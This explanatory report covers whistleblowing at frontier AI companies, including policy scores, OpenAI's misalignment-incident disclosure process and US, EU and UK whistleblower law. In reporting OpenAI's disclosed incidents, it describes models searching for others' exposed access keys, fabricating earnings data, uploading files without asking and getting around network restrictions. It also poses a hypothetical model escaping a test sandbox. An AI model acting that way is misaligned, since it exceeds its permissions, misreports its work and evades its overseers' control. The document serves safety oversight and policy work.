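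Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the public can't read. Meta publishes its harassment policy and a link to its reporting line. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a way for staff to report, anonymously if they wish, breaches of its AI safety framework and serious dangers to the public. Those reports would all reach the Chief AI Officer, which creates a conflict of interest when a complaint is about the officer's own decision.

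xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no public policy. It has stated that employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. Its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey were thin. Its internal policy explicitly covered only violations of law, so a dangerous but legal release would fall outside it. Staff could report anonymously, but xAI specified no technical measures to hide their identity, no deadlines and no particular forms of retaliation that it prohibited.

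### How the policies score

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute rated the policies on 29 criteria, scoring each from 0 to 10. It took most of the criteria from an international standard on whistleblowing systems, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. It based its ratings on public documents and the companies' own survey answers. It gave a 0 where it found no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as a bad policy.

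| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall, July 2026** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** | **1.0** |
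| Overall, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Among the other companies, Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 in July, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all received full marks for offering several reporting channels, protecting employees who make honest mistakes and covering breaches of their safety frameworks. OpenAI also earned full marks for its deadlines for handling reports, while Anthropic got no marks for this. Google received full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, OpenAI got half, and Anthropic and Meta got none. No company earned a point for watching for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, or for tracking measures such as the number of anonymous reports and the satisfaction of people who filed reports.

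Small differences in the overall scores mean little. For example, OpenAI got 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although its policy promises this and the previous edition gave it 10. The overall score is the average of the five category averages, so restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google. Meta's score may have improved partly because the institute had better information, since Meta answered the survey in 2026 but not for the previous edition. xAI stopped answering, so its July score relies on what it told the institute the year before.

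The institute also asked outside experts to grade each company's governance, including its structure and how it has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Among the top four companies, these grades differ more than the policy scores do. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but the company's conduct undermined it.

### Publishing figures as well as promises

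In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees and legal experts. AIWI's *AI Companies* distinguishes two levels of openness. At the first, a company publishes its policy, so that outsiders can see what it has promised. At the second, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, how many were anonymous, what happened as a result, and how many of the people who reported later left the company.

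No leading AI company publishes statistics on how employees use its whistleblowing channel. Anthropic has come closest. It has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI notes that it informally shared some information about use of its channel in a review with METR. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

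A count of reports is hard to interpret without the other figures. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees receives two safety reports in a year. Its systems may be very safe, or its staff may be afraid to use the reporting channel. Safety would be the more likely explanation if an anonymous survey found that nine in ten employees knew about the channel and trusted it. But if both people who reported had left within months, outsiders would have reason to suspect that staff were afraid.

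AIWI argues that publishing a policy would not harm a company, because procedures for handling complaints contain no trade secrets. Publishing figures on the policy's use is riskier, since describing a single case in a small team could identify the person who reported it, but annual totals for the whole company would largely avoid that problem. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

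### OpenAI's process for reporting model incidents

In September 2026, after an incident involving its AI agents and a German wiki, OpenAI introduced a process that can turn an employee's internal report into a public one. OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

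The process concerns misalignment, which means an AI system acting against what people intend. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe it, any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and choose one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI reports the incident publicly within six business days.
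- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI reports it publicly within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** OpenAI takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves another organisation. It may issue an initial notice in the meantime.

Security and legal obligations can delay OpenAI's release of details about an incident. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

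OpenAI published six incidents along with the process. In one, a model searched public code for other people's exposed access keys, then made up earnings data it couldn't find. In another, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, once in October and once in January. The public learned of the October upload about 11 months later. OpenAI said that decisions about AI's progress should rest on evidence that people outside the laboratories can examine (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

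This process gives the public more than an ordinary internal channel does, because it is meant to produce a public report without the employee having to break a confidentiality agreement. But OpenAI staff choose the track, and appeals go to leaders who may have reasons to keep an incident quiet. The process is also limited to what models do, so an employee who believed that managers had wrongly decided against calling the police about a user, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, would need another route.

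### Arguments for and against using internal channels

An internal report can work quickly. If the pathogen researcher reaches the Safety Advisory Group on Monday, its members can look at the test that afternoon and recommend delaying the release. A regulator would first need to find someone who understood the result, and might have no power to stop the release.

Colleagues can also examine the model, the full logs and the questions that produced the dangerous answers, none of which the researcher could safely give to a newspaper. If the researcher has misread the test, a colleague can point out the mistake before it harms anyone's reputation. If the danger is real, the company can fix it without showing attackers how to exploit it.

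Companies also benefit when these channels work, because an employee who gets a serious answer inside the company has less reason to contact a journalist. Transformer, whose reporter has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the media or legislators. This doesn't show how often internal channels fail, because employees whose complaints succeed rarely need to contact a reporter.

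The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those that a company's lawyers run. These lawyers have a duty to the company and don't have to pass complaints to the government. OpenAI's 2026 policy reduces this problem by giving Compliance the central role, but the legal team still receives some reports and helps investigate misconduct.

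Retaliation is another reason for caution. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays awards to some whistleblowers. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but 95% of the retaliation cases that the commission documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation:

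(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The true ratio could be quite different, because award winners aren't typical of everyone who reports. We should still expect some difference, since an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

Internal procedures can also take so long that outsiders lose the chance to act. An update within 30 days is reasonable for a complaint about expenses, but it could come weeks after the pathogen researcher's model is released. AIWI recommends that employees with a serious concern see an independent lawyer before they report it internally. The lawyer can tell them which protections apply and how to document the problem lawfully. With that advice, the researcher is ready to go to a regulator if the internal report fails.

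### Whether staff trust the channels and managers act

Employees may never use a good policy if they don't know about it or expect that using it will harm them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken part in training on the subject. AIWI campaigns on this issue, and a few quotations can't show how common such fears are. A company could show whether they were exaggerated by publishing regular staff surveys.

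Outsiders also can't tell from a policy what managers do with a warning. OpenAI's Compliance team may send a safety concern to the board's committee, but the policy doesn't show how often this happens or whether the committee has ever changed a decision as a result. OpenAI's retaliation check may also come too early. An employee who complains in January could hear from Compliance in March that all is well, then get a poor review in December or miss out on the next share sale.

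Meta is the clearest example of a gap between policy and conduct. Its policy score more than doubled between the two editions of the index, yet it has continued to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. According to the Future of Life Institute, each breach could cost her $50,000.

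## What the law protects, and why telling the press is protected least

When a company breaks its promise not to retaliate, the employee has to rely on the law. In the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, legal protection depends on what the employee reports and to whom, and it rarely covers telling a reporter.

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a group of computers meant to have no internet access. One of the company's security researchers finds a flaw that the model could probably use to get out, but the managers want to finish the tests before fixing it. The danger is realistic, since OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions in 2026. The researcher could tell a more senior manager, a government agency or a reporter.

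If the law protects a disclosure, the employer can't lawfully punish the researcher for making it. If the law doesn't protect it, an American company can usually dismiss the researcher and may be able to sue over a non-disclosure agreement, though the disclosure isn't necessarily a crime. The constitutional right to free speech is little help because it restrains the government, not private employers.

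### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Congress has protected private-sector workers industry by industry, usually for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts. The signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter complained that these laws didn't help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

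The researcher has the same problem, since a company can run a model in an insecure sandbox without clearly breaking any law. If the model got out and broke into a hospital's network, the researcher could probably report a computer crime. The law would protect the researcher better after the break-in than while there was still time to prevent it.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe that someone has broken a law and who report it to a government agency or a person with authority over them, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behaviour.

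New York's law is broader. It covers contractors and also protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. The researcher could safely tell a manager about the sandbox. The researcher would normally have to try to alert a supervisor before going to a public body, unless the danger was imminent and serious or the supervisor already knew and was unlikely to act. The law covers only reports to supervisors and public bodies, so it wouldn't protect a call to a reporter.

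### Securities law and share listings

Securities law protects many employees of listed companies, but mainly when they report that someone has deceived investors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The act protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

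At first the Labor Department read the act narrowly. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's contractors in 2014. Google DeepMind's American staff benefit from the 2010 change because its parent company, Alphabet, is listed.

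The 2010 change was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which also offers cash rewards, and double back pay for employees who suffer retaliation. Employees can claim that protection only if they reported to the commission before the retaliation. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, complained to senior managers and lost his job before he contacted the commission. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. An employee who tells a manager first, as most ethicists advise, therefore risks losing the stronger remedy.

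A separate rule from 2011, Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with the commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues stress that the commission can act even if the agreement deterred nobody. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the commission fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

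Even before an AI company lists its shares, it has to obey Rule 21F-17, and its employees can use Dodd-Frank. Listing adds Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects reports made to a manager. Listing also gives employees more official statements to check, because a listed company must describe its business and risks to investors.

Suppose the company's prospectus states that it tests every model in an isolated environment. The researcher knows this is false, and the truth might matter to investors, so telling a manager could count as reporting suspected fraud. But if the prospectus warns that models may escape from testing, the company may not have misled anyone, and the researcher could lose the protection for reporting fraud even though the danger is the same.

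Listing also weakens the company's financial hold over staff. Once any initial ban on sales expires, employees can sell the shares they own without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. They can still lose shares they have not yet earned.

Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the press, according to the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2007, Boeing dismissed two auditors who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that their story might have reached the authorities through the newspaper. In 2011 the court ruled against them because Congress had listed who could receive a protected report, and the media were not on the list.

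### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first major American law to protect warnings about catastrophic AI risks. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such companies, OpenAI and xAI, though others have probably crossed the threshold since. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

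Any employee can report a breach of SB 53, because the state's general law protects reports of illegal acts. SB 53 requires the larger companies to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI knowingly skipped a test that its framework required, for example, an engineer on another team could report that to the state.

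Warnings about dangers that break no law have narrower protection. To be protected, the employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deadly losses of control and some thefts of a model's weights. LawAI thinks the requirement could cover anyone who works on information security or only a small part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The sandbox researcher has a better claim to protection than most employees.

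The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
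- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that leaves its sandbox has evaded control, but the researcher also needs a reason to expect enormous harm. A likely $200 million in damage to other companies' systems would not be enough, and a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. LawAI says that even a risk of 49 deaths would be too small, and that harm spread over several incidents may not qualify. It worries that employees who can't calculate the damage will keep quiet.

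SB 53 protects reports to a manager, to a colleague in a covered role who can investigate, to the state attorney general or to a "federal authority". LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who reported a danger that breaks no law to that office could have no protection, even though it seems the obvious agency to tell.

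Larger companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the employee each month what they are doing about their report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to share it with that director.

SB 53's remedies are fairly strong on paper. An employee has to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The employee can ask a judge to block a dismissal while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether letting it stand would frighten other employees. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. However, the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier.

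Even a successful report may not reach the public. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to legislators, and from January 2027 must publish an annual summary without names. LawAI also points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The tests could therefore continue even if the researcher followed every rule and kept the job.

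### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators made several changes before the final votes to address opponents' concerns. They removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, limited several types of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum fine for other breaches from $10 million to $1 million. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, add that outside evaluators also lost their protection at the last minute. A company can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to silence the only independent people who have tested its model.

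San Francisco Public Press found that the definition of a protected employee was narrowed between 2 and 5 September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the outlet he could not recall the details. According to the outlet's article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, his spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in the discussions. The public record doesn't show who asked for which change.

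Some of the criticism goes too far. SB 53 can protect employees before harm occurs, because it covers reports of catastrophic risk, which by definition has not happened yet. San Francisco Public Press' comparison of whistleblower laws lists it as offering no such protection, but the harm requirement appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which mainly determines which employees qualify. One critic told the outlet that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to prove the scale of a disaster. They need only reasonable cause to believe it, which is easier to show, though a cautious employee may not want to test the difference in court.

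### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect warnings about much smaller dangers than SB 53 does. Its main sponsors are Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat. Coons's office argued that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage reports to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

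The bill covers current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. The sandbox flaw might count as both if the escaping model could copy itself to a computer that an outsider controls.

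The danger standard comes from a law for federal employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, who led the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that her force was too small to protect parks and roads properly, and the government later dismissed her. In applying the standard to her case, the courts considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. She did not have to show that anyone had broken a law, and she got her job back in 2011. A known flaw that a model could exploit during this week's tests would fit the standard well, but a general fear that AI will one day escape human control probably wouldn't.

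S. 1792 adds a difficulty that Chambers did not face. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". Under that wording, the researcher might have to show both that the sandbox was dangerous and that the company had dealt with the danger badly. If managers had added one more firewall, the company could argue that it had responded and that the researcher had no protection. The bill protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes there was a violation. This should reduce the problem, but nobody can be sure until courts have interpreted the phrase.

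Protected reports can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to address the problem. The bill does not mention reporters.

Employees who suffer retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could take the case to a jury in federal court. They could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. Arbitration is usually closed to the public, so this provision could also help outsiders learn what happened.

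Double back pay is worth less in an industry that pays so much in shares, because a court might count only the cash. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double pay for a year out of work would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would have earned anyway. Other damages might cover lost shares, but the case law is unsettled, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity.

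They also note that the bill leaves two groups exposed. Employees on work visas could lose their right to stay in the country along with their job. Outside evaluators often work for an organisation that the AI company does not pay, so they may not count as its employees or contractors. Such evaluators can learn a great deal. David Rein of METR, for example, found weaknesses in Anthropic's systems.

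### The bill's progress in Congress

Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, shows no action on the bill between its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 and June 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Grassley and Coons then submitted an amendment, SA 6115, on 24 June to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which leaves it available for a later vote but does not adopt it.

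The Senate committee had already finished its version of the defence bill on 16 June, so the full Senate or the negotiators would have had to add the amendment. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained (Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026)). The defence bill was not yet law, so the researcher could not rely on the amendment.

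A House subcommittee had proposed something narrower for the same defence bill. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a proposed Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with provisions for protected disclosures. It would cover the department's own use of AI, so it would do little for someone worried about a commercial company's test.

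The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan proposal, also contains whistleblower protections. It was still a draft in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues judged S. 1792 the stronger of the two. A weak federal law that replaced state rules would reduce protection for employees in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### European Union rules

European law protects some disclosures to the press. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has applied the Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work, and each member state implements it through its own laws.

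Suppose the researcher works in the company's Paris office. The directive protects reports of unlawful acts and acts that defeat the purpose of a law, so a danger alone isn't enough. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A leaky sandbox may breach those duties. The act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the company could argue the duties did not yet apply. But the researcher needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach.

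With those grounds, the researcher may tell the company or go directly to an authority. If retaliation follows, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. OpenAI's European appendix summarises the directive's rules on going public. In more detail, employees may do so if they meet one of these conditions:

- They have reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Authorities generally have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
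- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem, for example because someone may destroy evidence.

The second condition is the researcher's best argument, since the model could get out this week and it might then be impossible to recall every copy. The directive also protects the researcher from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but only for disclosing information reasonably necessary to reveal the breach.

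In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office. Ganz and Koch suggest that Americans might report their concerns there if no expert American agency is available. A San Francisco employee who did so might not be legally protected, because SB 53 protects reports of legal dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority, not to a European one, and the directive may not help someone whose job is in California.

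Human rights law may go further than the directive. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements, which were legal. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the fine violated his freedom of expression, because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to PwC. The European court accepted that legal but questionable conduct can be a matter of public interest, and many of AI employees' concerns are about such conduct. But Halet waited years for the ruling, and few employees could rely on getting a similar one when planning a disclosure.

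### British rules on wider disclosure

In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem. One is a likely danger to somebody's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Tribunals have generally taken "likely" to mean more probable than not, which suits ordinary workplace hazards better than a sandbox flaw with, say, a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

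A worker who meets this test can tell the employer. To tell a regulator, the worker must choose a body that the government has named for that kind of problem and reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. A hospital worker can usually find the right body, but an AI safety researcher may not be able to.

The act sets stricter conditions for protecting disclosures to anyone else, including reporters. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably given all the circumstances. The worker must also meet one of three conditions: they have already told the employer or the right regulator, they expect retaliation if they do, or no regulator is responsible and they expect the employer to hide evidence.

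Workers can skip that last requirement if the problem is exceptionally serious. The act does not define "exceptionally serious", but a model that could escape and attack hospitals would probably qualify. A tribunal deciding whether a worker acted reasonably considers who received the information, so the researcher would be safer describing the problem to one experienced journalist than posting the sandbox's network settings online.

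### The researcher's options compared

The table assumes the researcher works where each law applies and has an honest and reasonable belief in the warning. "No" means the law does not clearly protect that disclosure.

| Law | Telling a manager | Telling an agency | Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Only if the flaw suggests a breach of law | Only if the flaw suggests a breach of law | No |
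| SB 53 | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and the role qualifies | Yes, on the same terms, if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, normally after trying to alert a supervisor | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, at a listed company | Only if the flaw suggests fraud or a breach of securities rules | On the same terms, if it is a federal agency | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No, unless the researcher has also told the Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes, if it is the commission and the flaw suggests a securities violation | No |
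| S. 1792, not yet law | Probably, if the company has not responded appropriately | Probably, on the same terms | No |
| European Union rules | Yes, if the flaw may breach the AI Act | Yes, if the flaw may breach the AI Act | Yes, if it also meets a condition for going public |
| British law | Yes, if harm is likely | Yes, if it is the right body | Yes, on stricter terms |

In San Francisco today, the researcher's best option is probably to report to the state attorney general under SB 53, after a lawyer has checked that the law covers the researcher's job and the risk. A contractor who found the same flaw would have much weaker protection. Neither could count on keeping their job after telling a newspaper about the flaw.

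### Whether the law should protect disclosures to the press

Supporters of tighter limits worry about how many people would use the protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, more might use the protection unfairly against companies. He thought the law had to protect the public while taking seriously companies' fears about trade secrets and bad publicity. He was discussing whistleblower protection in general, but his concern applies most strongly to disclosures to the press, because a newspaper story is harder to correct than a private report.

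American trade secret law makes a similar distinction. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It gives no such immunity for telling a reporter.

If the law protected employees who go to the press, companies might also share less with their own staff. Executives might let only a few trusted people see unpublished safety findings if everyone who now has access could take them to a newspaper without risking their job. Fewer employees would then be able to notice a problem and report it, whether to a manager or to anyone else.

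The argument for official channels depends on officials acting on the reports they receive. LawAI finds that no federal authority has clear jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks and that California's emergency office lacks clear power to make companies change course. Ganz and Koch cite a whistleblower charity's survey of frontier AI employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer such a survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, but their doubt is reasonable because no agency is responsible for inspecting sandboxes.

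Federal employees have had protection for direct public disclosure for decades, so Gitau and colleagues aren't quite right to call it unprecedented in the United States. Chambers spoke to a newspaper. In 2015, the Supreme Court also sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some long flights during a hijacking alert. The law for federal employees excludes classified information and disclosures that a statute forbids. Congress could write similar exceptions for AI companies, though it would also have to deal with trade secrets.

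If press protection doubled each employee's chance of speaking in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, with 20 fearful employees, the chance of at least one harmful disclosure would rise from about 10% to 18%. The chance of at least one justified disclosure would rise from 46% to 71%. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad the harmful disclosures are, so a well-designed law would try to encourage only the justified ones.

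Gitau and colleagues propose that the law protect employees who go public after official or internal reports have failed, when they reasonably believe the danger is imminent and serious, or when they reasonably believe that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover classified information. The retaliation condition is the weak point, because many AI employees already fear retaliation for reporting internally and could claim the right to go straight to the press. The European version is narrower because the employee must have reason to fear the consequences of reporting to an authority, which may be able to keep the report confidential.

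European-style conditional protection seems better for AI, at least until an American agency has both the expertise and the power to respond. Congress could also copy the European limit on what employees may reveal. The law would then protect the researcher for telling a newspaper that the company was still testing a dangerous model in a sandbox it knew to be faulty, but not for publishing instructions on how to escape the sandbox.

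## Statistics and experiments from other industries: who reports, what it costs and what it uncovers

Whistleblower laws and company policies are based on the assumption that employees will report more if they suffer less for it. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly on fraud. Fraud cases produce court records and fines, and usually show whether the whistleblower was right. AI companies have had too few cases for similar statistics, so anyone designing protections for AI employees has to rely on evidence from other industries.

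### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help governments design an office that would take reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Research on each case typically took 90 to 180 minutes. It used interviews, reputable newspapers and some academic work to fill in 58 fields on matters such as the whistleblower's motives and treatment.

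The typical whistleblower in the sample was a man in his mid-forties with a postgraduate degree and a good position in an organisation of more than 10,000 people. At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders. The wrongdoing was usually still going on, and in the cases Beri and Baker could date, it had lasted a median of three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of finding out.

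| Finding | Share of the 30 cases | Likely effect of choosing famous cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% | Perhaps too high, if reporters prefer sympathetic people |
| Sought anonymity | 13% | Too low, because a named person makes a better story |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Probably too high, because dismissals and lawsuits make news |
| Career suffered | 43–57% | Probably too high, for the same reason |
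| Made the first report to an outsider | 50% | Probably too high, because problems solved internally stay private |
| Made the last report to an outsider | At least 83% | Too high, for the same reason |

Beri and Baker confirmed retaliation in 17 cases and couldn't rule it out in three more. They give percentages as ranges because some facts are missing. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17–30% of the whistleblowers. One of them was Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian utility and earned $2.5 million from the settlement.

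Beri and Baker acknowledge that every whistleblower in the sample succeeded and that most are famous. People whose warnings went nowhere are missing, and so are people who never spoke. This could change the results a great deal. Suppose that 30% of all whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and that retaliation makes a case four times as likely to become well known. Among well-known cases, the rate would then be

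(0.30 × 4) ÷ (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 63%

which is within the range that Beri and Baker found. The true rate could also be higher than theirs, if the harshest employers frighten people into dropping the matter before anyone hears of it. And 30 cases are few. Even in a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

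The finding on moral motives has a different weakness. Beri and Baker judged 26 whistleblowers to be morally motivated, four to be unclear and none to lack moral motives. They tried to allow for flattering self-descriptions by consulting several accounts of each case and considering colleagues who had stayed silent, but they left the colleagues out of the published dataset because the data on them was too sparse. If most of those colleagues also disapproved of the wrongdoing, moral motives don't explain why some people spoke up and others didn't.

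Moral motives do appear in a group chosen differently. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under a law that could pay them 15–25% of the money recovered. The whistleblowers still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

The obstacles that whistleblowers overcame are probably more useful for designing an AI office. At least 47% faced social pressure, at least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Each figure could be close to 80%, because accounts of a successful disclosure often leave out the fears that preceded it. In terms of the earlier decision rule, many of these people thought they had a low chance of success as well as a high chance of retaliation, and protection addresses only the retaliation.

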